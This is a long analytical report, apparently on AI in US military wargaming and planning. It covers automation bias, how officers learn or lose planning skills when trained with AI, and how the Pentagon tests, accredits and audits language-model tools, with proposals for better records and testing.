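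The West Point researchers report that cadets and civilians rejected right advice at similar rates, 44 and 45 per cent, and conclude that training had not reduced aversion. These figures are probably far too high. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 trials, but the AI gave right advice in only about half of the 516. If all 229 were rejections of right advice, the cadets would have turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count most likely includes cadets who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

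Planners sometimes have good reason to distrust the tools. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands an air assault brigade that has brought AI into all its staff sections, told Breaking Defense that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so are not good for developing courses of action (*Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). If that is true of the tools his staff has, planners are right to reject the plans those tools produce. The brigade would need to test again when it gets a better model.

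### How much should airmen trust agents?

The US Air Force wants its people to become more comfortable with AI. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) cites an expert at an Air Force conference the same month, who said the service must build trust in AI. Operators in DASH 3 had already reported growing trust in the tools.

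More trust is not always an improvement. Suppose a campaign to build trust persuades planners to accept 95 per cent of right advice instead of 80, but they now catch only 20 per cent of the errors instead of 80. If their fallback still works half the time, the formula gives these results:

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine right 90% of the time | 85% | 89% |
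| Machine right 60% of the time | 70% | 63% |

Greater trust in AI helps planners if the tool is good but does harm if it is poor. An agent may be good at scheduling tankers and poor at predicting how an enemy general will respond, so the Air Force needs its people to trust agents for particular tasks rather than be enthusiastic about AI in general. A survey that measures only how much airmen trust AI can't distinguish task-specific trust from general enthusiasm.

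### When AI widens judgement

AI can also improve judgement by raising something that none of the planners had considered. The clearest example is the fuel shortage that the agent at Leavenworth flagged. Hauck reports that the agent uncovered blind spots in the officers' plans and encouraged more creative thinking, though this is the college's own assessment of its exercise.

The Marine students were far more likely to use the model early in planning, especially during mission analysis, when a staff is still broadening its view of the problem. Fewer used it in later steps, but those who did reported better answers. Students also used it more outside their own specialties. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to consult it when an exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and often found its answers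 redundant. Chapa and Cantu base these findings on surveys and the vendor's usage data, which don't measure whether the students' plans improved.

The artillery officer had good reason to ask for help with logistics, but he was also poorly placed to notice a wrong answer. In an invented example, a machine is right 60 per cent of the time. A novice whose own answers are right 30 per cent of the time, and who accepts 95 per cent of the machine's right answers and catches 20 per cent of its errors, improves to 60 per cent. A specialist whose own answers are right 70 per cent of the time, and who accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and catches 80 per cent of the errors, improves to 81 per cent. The novice gains more but ends up only about as accurate as the machine. A staff would do best to let its novices use the tool and have a specialist check the result.

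When officers use the tool probably matters too. Officers who have already listed the risks themselves can use a model's list to find what they missed, with little danger of anchoring. If they start with the model's list, they may never produce their own.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The most common advice is to plan before seeing the machine's answer. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend it, and the West Point experiment had everyone identify the aircraft before receiving advice. That may partly explain why the cadets made so few errors, but the researchers did not test a group that saw the advice first. The War College game suggests that delaying access is not enough, because the team asked for a plan as soon as it could. Writing down a plan beforehand would at least give officers something to compare with the machine's.

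Showing users more information has had mixed results. In the Israeli experiment, it made people more willing to act on the AI's intelligence, but that doesn't mean they got better at telling good intelligence from bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs push users to verify the output themselves. Explanations that were simplistic or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust. The logistics officer can check a statement that the track bears 12 tonnes and a loaded truck weighs 20, but "Route assessed as suitable" gives her nothing to check. A confidence score is useful in the same way only if someone has compared past scores with what happened.

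Two sources give some indirect support for planting errors in exercises. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people stay more alert when a machine's accuracy varies, and Wilcox and Metcalf want officers to "break models in training" to see how the tools fail. Neither source tested whether planted errors make a staff better at catching real ones later.

Planted errors would also let an organiser measure *d*, the share of wrong advice that a staff rejects. Ten errors would be too few, because if officers caught six of them, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. The organiser should plant some good but surprising recommendations as well. Otherwise a staff could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

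A dissenter is a person or second model that argues against the machine's recommendation. Neither the West Point nor the Israeli experiment included one. Part of the case for dissent is that the NASA crews talked less when automation gave them an answer. Hay also wants leaders to question the AI in front of their subordinates. A dissenter should help a staff catch more errors but will also persuade it to drop some good plans, so dissent is most useful where the machine performs poorly. A second copy of the same model may make the same mistakes as the first, so an officer who knows the ground is a better choice if one is available.

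The evidence for training is the most encouraging, but the West Point comparison cannot show which training helped. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did, yet knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict automation bias after the researchers controlled for other differences. Selection, general military education or motivation might explain the cadets' results instead. Horowitz and Kahn earlier found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much. Very short courses might therefore increase misplaced trust, but the finding comes from comparing different people at one time, so it doesn't prove this.

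Practice with the particular tool probably also matters. Many of the Marine students were eager but inexperienced, and became frustrated when they could not get useful answers. Chapa and Cantu recommend coaching, prepared prompts and fixed points at which a team must compare its own analysis with the model's. A compulsory checkpoint before planners have done their own analysis would make them more likely to anchor on the model's answer.

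No one has properly tested any of these remedies on exhausted officers. Officers who learn in a classroom to check the AI's advice may stop doing so after three nights without sleep. Hay proposes studying units at the Army's combat training centres, comparing sleep-deprived soldiers with rested ones, and varying whether the AI presents its advice as confidence scores, ranked lists or colour codes.

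## Do officers learn more or less when the machine does the staff work?

No military school appears to have published a test of how well officers plan without AI after training with it. Researchers in other fields have run such tests on pupils, students and software engineers. People who let AI produce their answers mostly did worse once they lost it, while those who used it to explain things tended to do as well or better. If the same is true of staff planning, the effect on officers will depend largely on which parts of the work they hand over to AI.

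### Planning with the tool and without it

Suppose software tells the logistics officer in the river crossing to send the fuel forward the evening before. An observer can tell whether she learned anything from this only at the next crossing, if the network is down and she has to think of the fuel herself.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a measure for this, called the skilling effect (λ). For a planning course, it would be

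λ = unaided score after training with the tool − unaided score after training without it

If an officer rises from 50 points to 60 on a course with AI but would have reached 65 doing the staff work by hand, λ is −5. A before-and-after comparison would miss this loss, because officers improve on any decent course.

Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, borrow three terms from medicine for the ways AI can damage skills. Never-skilling means failing to develop a skill, deskilling means losing one, and mis-skilling means learning to do something wrongly. A captain in a first staff job is more at risk of never-skilling, and a colonel who planned by hand for twenty years, of deskilling.

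### Effort or repetition

One view is that officers learn to plan through the effort of planning. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop intuition through practice and that relying on AI erodes it. They are defending what the Prussian theorist Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. Their argument is theoretical, but it is consistent with what a teacher at the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Warfare School saw. Aich reports in *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* that students with weak planning skills often missed serious flaws in polished AI output, while stronger planners found them quickly. All the students had first learned the planning process by hand.

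The opposing view is that much staff work teaches very little. Aich also reports that students were spending too much time formatting documents and drawing diagrams. One AI tool cut the time for command-and-control diagrams from hours to 20 or 30 minutes, and teams used the time saved to compare several command arrangements instead of presenting one. In *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, Delaporte (2026) expects junior leaders to test several manoeuvres in minutes and get more practice making decisions. She also warns that inexperienced users may become dependent on the tools.

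Officers may learn more when a machine does some tasks and less when it does others. Drawing neat boxes probably teaches an officer little, but adding up truck weights by hand may be how she notices that the track will not bear them. It is hard to know in advance which chores will teach her something.

In the Leavenworth game, groups using AI played 2.25 to 4.5 times as many turns as the manual groups, which gives a rough idea of how much effort might be worth giving up for more turns. If learning simply adds up over turns, the AI groups learned more overall as long as they learned more than 22 to 44 per cent as much per turn as the manual groups. This calculation overstates the benefit of extra turns, because players usually learn less from later turns than from the first few.

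### What the schools have tried

| School | What students did | What the school reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expeditionary Warfare School | 13 of 23 volunteers finished an elective, producing ten planning tools | Teachers' observations |
| Marine Corps War College | Used AI for intelligence, courses of action and wargame predictions | No results for its own students |
| Naval War College | Two students built a tool for assessing courses of action | The tool, and an award for its builders |
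| Army War College | Planned mostly by hand while a language model helped referee | Teachers' opinion that the game succeeded |
| Command and General Staff College | 130 students each built an AI agent | Completion of the course |

None of these reports includes a test of how officers plan without AI. The only outcome figure in *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* (2025) comes from the head of Ethos, a company that sells AI training. He said that an unnamed Navy department customer had halved its course failure rate. That customer may not be the college, and a failure rate can fall because a course got easier.

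People who build a tool may learn much more than those who later use it. The U.S. Naval War College reports that two of its students, both majors, spent more than 300 hours building theirs. Writing such software requires someone to spell out what makes a course of action succeed, which is good practice in planning. The Marine volunteers each put in 10 to 80 extra hours. The U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* describes a course whose 130 students also built agents for their future units. These courses may well teach officers to use AI, but that is a different skill from planning without it.

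*Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* puts more emphasis on practice. It proposes a game in which a cadet receives orders and a map, then makes a series of decisions against an AI opponent. A second AI acts as referee and controls what each side can see, so the opponent also has to work with incomplete information. Separate software keeps track of units and supplies. After each game, the cadet gets feedback and can play again without waiting for an instructor. The platform is a proposal, so there are no learning results yet.

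Military schools also seldom measured learning from games before AI arrived. The platform's designers cite Kate Kuehn, who found little research on the subject and listed six difficulties, including players who exploit the rules and the problem of grading individuals in a team. In *Wargaming Preferences*, Rosen and Kerr (2024) studied how a Naval War College game changed students' preferences about learning.

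AI may soon help to grade officers as well. *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced a Joint Warfighter Evaluation on 22 September 2026 for colonels and Navy captains seeking promotion. *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions* (Davis, 2026) summarises a report in The Hill that each service will choose its own format, with digital wargames and AI-enabled evaluations among the options. Such a test could show who performs well under pressure, but measuring how training with AI affected them would also require a comparable group that trained without it.

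Written work will be poor evidence of learning if students can use AI to produce it. The US Army War College gave its oral comprehensive examination to commercial AI models, and no faculty member failed any of them. The same examination could still test officers who have to answer without AI.

### Experiments in other fields

The table covers five experiments that gave some people access to AI and later tested everyone without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises four of them, and *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes the work of Bastani and colleagues. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around the average.

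| Experiment | Who took part and what they did | AI group's later result without AI | Resemblance to staff planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues, 2025 | About 1,000 high-school pupils practised mathematics | 17% lower in the exam | Weak: problems with one right answer |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 1,222 people did mathematics and reading tasks | 0.42 SD lower | Weak: short individual tasks |
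| Shen and Tamkin, 2026 | Professional engineers learned a new software library | 17% lower in a quiz | Moderate: professionals on an unfamiliar problem |
| Barcaui, 2025 | 120 people studied with or without a chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days | Weak task, but a realistic delay |
| Contractor and Reyes, 2026 | 211 students had one study session | 0.27 SD higher, with most of the gain left a week later | Weak to moderate: learning concepts |

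The pupils in Bastani's study did 48 per cent better during practice with AI, so their teachers could easily have concluded that they were learning more.

In three of the experiments, the results varied with how people used AI. In Liu and colleagues' work, the losses were concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Engineers who delegated the work to AI learned less than those who stayed engaged with it. Contractor and Reyes's students gained most when they asked for explanations, while those who had AI generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to AI. But participants chose how to use AI, and people who ask for explanations may simply be keener to learn.

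*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students with AI access scored higher on the first test but were also more likely to break its rules, which could have inflated their scores. A smaller gain remained a week later.

A smaller study tested whether programming students knew what was in their own work, which is closer to a staff's problem. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the 29 students who wrote code with AI averaged 0.41 on a quiz about the content, and the 26 who wrote without it averaged 0.53. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the AI group had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. A brigade staff has to explain its plan to battalions and change it when something goes wrong, so a similar gap would matter even if the written plan were excellent.

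Other results are weaker or harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. Those who asked may have been worse at the puzzles from the start. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment that found no loss or gain once the help ended, and cautions that losses measured soon after using AI do not establish lasting damage.

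Evidence of experts losing an existing skill comes mainly from medicine. After clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent when they worked without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that only 19 doctors took part, that the patients before and after differed, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. Searching an image for growths is also more like identifying aircraft than planning a campaign.

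The closest experiment to a post-game review comes from therapy training. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students practised with AI and then received randomly chosen kinds of review. They rated their learning 1.29 points higher on a seven-point scale when AI feedback came with reflection on particular things they had said. Feedback with reflection on the whole session made almost no difference. Although these are self-ratings, they suggest that a tool like Mindgame's should prompt players to reflect on a particular decision, such as why they committed the reserve on turn three.

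### Learning the wrong lesson

A faulty game can teach people something false, which trainers call negative learning. If the referee lets loaded fuel trucks drive down a track that is too muddy for them, the officers learn that trucks can use it. Repetition makes this worse, because each success gives them another reason to believe it.

Officers who play many games under a referee they can persuade, like the language models in the role-playing test, may also learn to write persuasive orders instead of sound ones.

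Games run entirely by people have similar problems. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, warn that officers who know how an exercise works may learn to succeed within the scenario without learning to face a thinking enemy. They propose using adaptive AI opponents. These should be harder to predict than a fixed script, but models also behave in patterns that frequent players will learn.

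Subject knowledge is one defence against AI errors. Stenson, in *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force*, describes a doctrine test question that an AI had based on an outdated manual. The person preparing the test noticed only because they were an expert. Students are much less likely to notice, since they are still learning the material.

### The jobs designers would keep

In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), James Moorhouse, the Australian practitioner mentioned earlier, lists the work he thinks still needs a person.

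| Job | His reason | Would a better model remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the sponsor's real question | The sponsor has to trust someone enough to reveal it | Only if sponsors come to trust software in this way |
| Reading the room | A transcript can show that a player went quiet, but not why | Partly |
| Settling a disputed ruling | Someone with standing must decide and defend it | No, because the players have to accept the authority behind it |
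| Separating real insights from quirks of the game | Someone must choose an explanation to stand behind | Partly, since AI can already do some of the analysis |
| Giving the sponsor bad news | Someone has to sign the report and defend it | Only if sponsors accept a model's word |

Most of these reasons concern trust and responsibility, which may change as people get used to the tools. Naval War College wargamers writing in War on the Rocks give a different reason for keeping human players, which is that a game is meant to study their decisions. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that even a model able to mirror human decisions would not capture how weird people are. That might not hold for future models. In an educational game, however, even better models would not remove the need for human players, because the players are there to practise.

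The effect on learning is less clear when agents help build the game. Moorhouse would let them draft scenarios, but he worries that junior designers will miss the years of writing bad ones that taught his generation to recognize good work. They will need that skill for as long as someone has to check the agents' drafts.

### A test without the tool

The Army War College could run a useful trial with the game it already has. War Room reports that the college wants the game to work for 400 students in 24 seminars. The college could randomly assign twelve seminars to plan with AI and twelve to plan by hand, giving both groups the same number of hours. The AI seminars could then play extra turns, the main benefit supporters expect.

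About six weeks later, every officer would plan alone and without AI for a new scenario with a different terrain, enemy and hidden problem. Halfway through, the organisers would announce something unexpected and ask for a revised plan. Human referees would apply rules that neither group had practised, because otherwise officers who had learned the software's quirks would score well. Several graders would mark each plan without knowing how its author had trained.

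Officers in the same seminar learn from each other, so their scores are not independent. If scores within a seminar have a correlation of 0.05 (an assumption), 400 officers provide about as much information as 224 independent ones. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 SD. It would probably detect a loss as large as the one Liu and colleagues measured, but it could easily miss a gain as small as Contractor and Reyes's. Testing everyone before the course would make the trial more sensitive.

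The college should also test both groups with AI, since most graduates will have it in their next job. Officers trained with AI might do better on that test and worse on the unaided one. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) wants commanders to decide which skills soldiers must still be able to perform without machine help, then train and assess soldiers on those skills. A headquarters that expects jamming to cut its network would give more weight to the unaided score.

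## Who checks the tools before their results shape plans?

An officer who has learned to plan without the machine can catch some of its mistakes during the game. The results then go to people who did not take part and have much less information with which to judge them. No single US office oversees all military wargames, and the Pentagon's manual for testing AI under realistic conditions does not cover language models. In practice, the official who requested a game decides how much to rely on it.

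### From the game to the plan

GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), the wargaming review mentioned in the first section, describes how games are usually commissioned and their results used. A sponsor pays for a game. A provider, such as a war college, research centre or contractor, runs it and writes a report, which the sponsor may use or ignore. Some results lead to more games or a simulation study, and others inform decisions. The Marine Corps used wargames, exercises and other analysis to choose what to buy and what to give up in a ten-year reorganisation. The Space Force credits its Schriever games with influencing space doctrine and national policy. Joint doctrine also calls for commands to wargame possible courses of action when they write war plans.

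Officials told GAO that no single game should justify a major decision. That principle limits the harm a faulty game can do. They also said they find it hard to trace a policy back to one game. This makes the harm hard to undo, because when a fault turns up in a game's software, planners may not know which decisions to revisit.

In the river crossing, an AI referee might wrongly let loaded fuel trucks use the farm track. The table shows how this hypothetical error carries through later documents.

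| Stage | What the error becomes | Who could catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruling | The trucks get through | The logistics officer, if she reads the ruling |
| Game report | "Fuel arrived on time in most turns" | An analyst who compares the report with the log |
| War plan | A fuel timetable that relies on the track | An engineer who surveys the track, or an exercise with loaded trucks |
| Budget | Fewer floating bridges | A budget official who asks for the evidence |
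| Doctrine | Advice that minor roads can carry fuel | A unit that tries it |

The logistics officer can fix the error in a minute, but the budget official sees only a sentence about fuel arriving on time, with no mention of mud.

Whoever runs a game may have a stake in the result. Officials at one combatant command told GAO about a game run by an aerospace contractor that seemed to favour systems the contractor was selling. Military providers can also be biased if they want to spare their leaders embarrassment. Officials at several organisations said they preferred government-developed software because they could see how it worked. AFSIM, the simulation inside GenWar Sim and WarMatrix, is government-owned, but staffs now use commercial language models too, and the buyer cannot see how the vendor trained them.

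### How the military checks a simulation

*DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, a Department of Defense instruction that took effect in September 2024, divides the checking of models and simulations into three steps. Verification means checking that software does what its designers specified. If they specified that a 20-tonne truck gets stuck on a track that bears 12 tonnes, a tester sends one down the simulated track to see whether it gets stuck. Validation, the comparison with the real world described in the first section, would mean checking the 12-tonne figure against real tracks after rain. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a stated purpose. An official might accept the simulation for comparing two crossing sites but refuse it for estimating losses.

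Each service has final authority to validate how a shared simulation represents its own forces, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has that authority for foreign forces. A language model that plays a Chinese commander represents foreign forces, so on a plain reading the agency should decide whether the model is realistic enough. The agency does not appear to have published any such decision.

Officials may sensibly check a tool less when its results matter less. A classroom game needs far less checking than a game that informs a war plan. But a staff that liked a tool in the classroom may well take it to a real headquarters, and the earlier approval does not cover that use.

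### Why language models fit the process badly

Accreditation applies to a specific version of a model, so when a vendor replaces the model, the old evidence no longer covers what the staff is using. A new prompt can change a model's behaviour as much as a new version does, as the experiments with goals and deadlines showed.

Testers also have to run a language model many times. A conventional simulation gives the same answer each time it starts from the same seed, but in the refereeing experiment described earlier, about one free ruling in seven changed on a rerun. If a model gives a bad ruling on 5 per cent of runs, a tester who submits the same order 20 times has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no bad ruling (0.95²⁰). It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The tester has to repeat those runs for each new order and each new version of the model.

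Validation needs what the instruction calls a referent, a body of established knowledge to compare the model with. Engineers have fired enough missiles to provide one for missile ranges, but there has been no modern war between the United States and China to provide one for a model of that conflict. Older campaign simulations have the same problem. Past wars are a less useful substitute when testing a language model, because its training text probably includes accounts of how they ended.

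The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (December 2024), a manual for AI-enabled systems, addresses some of these problems. It requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, and to evaluate people and machine together. But as issued, the manual did not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The department planned to add both once test procedures matured. The manual therefore does not cover language models that referee games or Red players that learned by playing against themselves.

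The writers had some reason to wait. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a Department of Defense web page on testing during development, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging". The older instruction still applies because it covers any model that supports the department's decisions, but it contains no method for testing a language model.

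### Rewards for using AI, and a month to check it

Hegseth's January 2026 orders give officers stronger reasons to use AI than to check it. An organiser who leaves AI out of an exercise risks a budget review, but the orders set no comparable penalty for adding an unchecked tool. Checking also takes time and may embarrass the tool's owner. The easiest way to comply is probably to put a chatbot on the staff's screens and mention it in the report.

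The Department of War plans to tie a tool's funding partly to its usage. This has some merit, because officers tend to abandon a bad tool. But the threat of a budget review gives them a reason to keep using a bad one, so high usage shows little about whether the tool is good.

The services' own procedures also take much longer than the 30-day target for fielding new models. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Courtney (2026) points out that the services routinely take three to six months or longer just to authorise software for their networks. Authorisation to run on a network also does not show that a model referees fairly.

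Testers also have more models to examine. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the number of vendors authorised to provide frontier AI on the department's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. If each vendor released a new model every three months, testers would have 32 a year to check.

### The cost of waiting

Officials reply that delay does harm too. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that the department historically used AI too little and must now move fast, the Institute for National Strategic Studies reports. Hegseth's memo describes a cycle in which operators try tools in the field, report back within days, and learn faster from failures.

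This argument has considerable merit. A staff that waits six months for approval uses an older model or none in the meantime, and the older model has its own faults. Newer models are much better at calculation, so in a game that depends on fuel consumption, a staff with an approved model from 2025 might get worse results than one with an unchecked model from this autumn.

Exercises also seem the safest place to find faults, since a faulty tool does less harm in a rehearsal than in combat. No official appears to have made that argument explicitly, but it fits the memo's approach. It holds only if the organisers look for faults, because officers can easily miss a believable error or an omission unless somebody compares the output with a known answer.

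A short test before each change of model would address much of the officials' concern. A staff college could keep 200 orders from old games, each raising a question with a settled answer, such as whether a truck is too heavy for a track, and run each new model on them overnight. If the model got 180 right, its true accuracy on such orders would probably be between 85 and 93 per cent. A staff could then reject a model that was clearly worse than the old one without delaying the others by more than a day. The test would not show whether the model plays Red as a real enemy would behave.

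### The testers, cut and partly rebuilt

The office that wrote the AI manual is now much smaller. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, runs this office, which independently judges for the Pentagon whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth ordered deep cuts there in May 2025, saying that an internal review had found redundant functions that hampered the rapid fielding of weapons and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

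GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorised civilian posts before and after the order. The totals are sums of its figures.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
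| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026, the department had restored 15 of the 59 lost posts, ten of them in space and cyber work. In a letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross give a higher starting figure of 126 posts, which they also attribute to GAO. The two counts may include different kinds of staff. Warren and Norcross are Democrats who want Hegseth to reverse the cuts.

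The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The staff were describing cuts to their own office, but GAO agreed with them about capacity. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that the department also stopped the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the research centre that supported the office. The stoppage disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

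Most wargaming tools were probably never on the office's list, which covers weapon programmes and other major systems. Even among weapons, the list included only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). The cuts matter to wargaming mainly because the test procedures for language models still have to be written, and the office responsible for the manual has about half the posts it had. The separate office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts that February.

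Outsiders can also see less of the testing office's work. According to the letter, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon defends the cuts as saving money.

By contrast, Congress used the defence act for fiscal year 2026 to require the department to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. The act also ordered the creation of a team to assess AI models across the department. According to Courtney, the team must be formed by June 2026 and its assessment framework is due by June 2027, some seventeen months after Hegseth's order to speed up.

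Handbooks provide some guidance in the meantime. Pentagon officials told GAO that they find the British Ministry of Defence's wargaming handbook helpful. NATO's handbook warns against predicting outcomes from a wargame alone or using one to validate a model. That advice also applies to games with AI in them, but an allied staff would need more specific guidance to decide whether the current version of a model is fit to play Red.

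### Proposals for new checks

Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal, but they say the department has not built the capacity to evaluate the AI tools it now lets through. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, meaning confidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum named no office to provide that assurance and directed no money to it, but repeated the demand for new models within a month.

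They also write that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating the seven priority projects and said nothing about their status. The second claim is too strong, because the department had announced Agent Network's partners in June. But it does not appear to have published any demonstration results, so outsiders cannot tell what the faster approach has achieved.

Each service currently sets its own standard of evidence, and an Air Force test carries no formal weight with the Navy. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, proposes a joint board that would match the amount of testing to the risk. Chatbots and document summarisers would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools that support a mission, such as logistics optimisers, would get a 15-day review in which one service builds on another's tests. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would go through full testing. After fielding,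 software would monitor for drift, a gradual change in a tool's performance.

This is a practical way to balance speed and care, although Courtney gives no estimate of its cost and does not discuss wargames. A planning agent would presumably get the 15-day review. A program that summarises games might need only the 72-hour check, yet a summary that leaves out the fuel trucks could do as much damage as a bad ruling. Courtney would also base full testing on the 2024 manual, which someone would first have to extend to generative AI.

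In *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a central body for wargaming, the Crisis Simulation Center of Excellence, under a "Wargaming Czar" who would report directly to the secretary. The center would set measures of effectiveness, publish an annual report on lessons learned and require every service to submit its data.

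Common data would help, but the proposal has two weaknesses. The same centre would promote AI in wargames and judge how well the games work, so it would need an outside body to check its scores. ARI also does not define effectiveness. It complains that games seldom change doctrine, which suggests counting the games that do, but a persuasive game could change doctrine even if its referee was faulty. A better measure would be the share of a game's findings that real units confirm in an exercise.

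Neither proposal will achieve much unless the department keeps better records. GAO made ten recommendations in 2023, and the department agreed with all of them. GAO reports that seven remain open, including a common standard for reporting wargame data and an assessment of the risks of relying on outside providers. The three closed recommendations concern education and qualifications for wargamers in the Navy, Air Force and Space Force.

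### A record that an outsider could audit

An auditor who did not attend the event needs enough material to trace a finding to the ruling behind it. The table lists a practical minimum.

| What to record | What an auditor could check | In the river crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The game's purpose, sponsor and provider | Whether the tool suited the job, and who stood to gain | To compare two crossing sites for a brigade plan |
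| Model name, exact version, settings and dates | Whether any earlier test covers this model | The model changed between turns four and five |
| Every prompt, including standing instructions | Whether the wording steered the result | "Red must retake the bridge by noon" |
| Source documents and their dates | Whether the model had current and relevant facts | A list of truck weights, but no rainfall data |
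| Full outputs and random draws | Whether the report matches what happened | The ruling that let the trucks through |
| Each human override, with name and reason | What people caught, and what they let pass | The logistics officer stops the trucks |
| Results with and without the tool | Whether the tool made a difference | A referee's own ruling on the same move |

The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction already requires records of a model's version, intended use, data sources and known limits. Courtney would add an "AI bill of materials" listing a model's components, training data, security tests and licence terms. Neither list includes the prompts used in a particular game, the overrides, or a comparison with people working unaided. The earlier sections suggest that the value of a game's result often depends on these three things.

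If staff override a model only twice in a game, the model may have been excellent, or the staff may have been too tired to catch its errors. An auditor can find out by drawing 100 rulings at random and asking experts to judge them again. If ten are wrong, the true share of wrong rulings across the game is probably between 6 and 17 per cent, and the auditor can check how many of those ten the staff corrected.

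Comparing results with and without the tool need not double the length of the game. A human referee could write a ruling on one order in ten, chosen at random, before seeing the model's. A game with 300 orders would yield 30 pairs of rulings. If the rulings differed in six pairs, the true rate of disagreement would probably lie between 10 and 37 per cent, which is a rough but useful estimate. A third person, who does not know which ruling came from the model, could then say which was better. This would compare only rulings, and an organiser would still need separate staffs working with and without AI to compare whole plans.

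Vendors retire old models, so an auditor may be unable to rerun a game a year later. The record therefore has to contain the full outputs. Most serious games are also classified, so their auditors would need clearances. Outside auditors for these games would have to be cleared people from outside the sponsor's chain of command, such as GAO auditors or another service's wargamers.

The Joint Staff could start by making the full record a condition of the next award from its wargaming fund. The fund has provided about $10 million a year since 2015, mostly in awards of $200,000 to $500,000, and sponsors who take the money must already upload information about their games to a central repository. Uploading is optional for other sponsors, and some wargaming officials told GAO that they had never heard of the repository.
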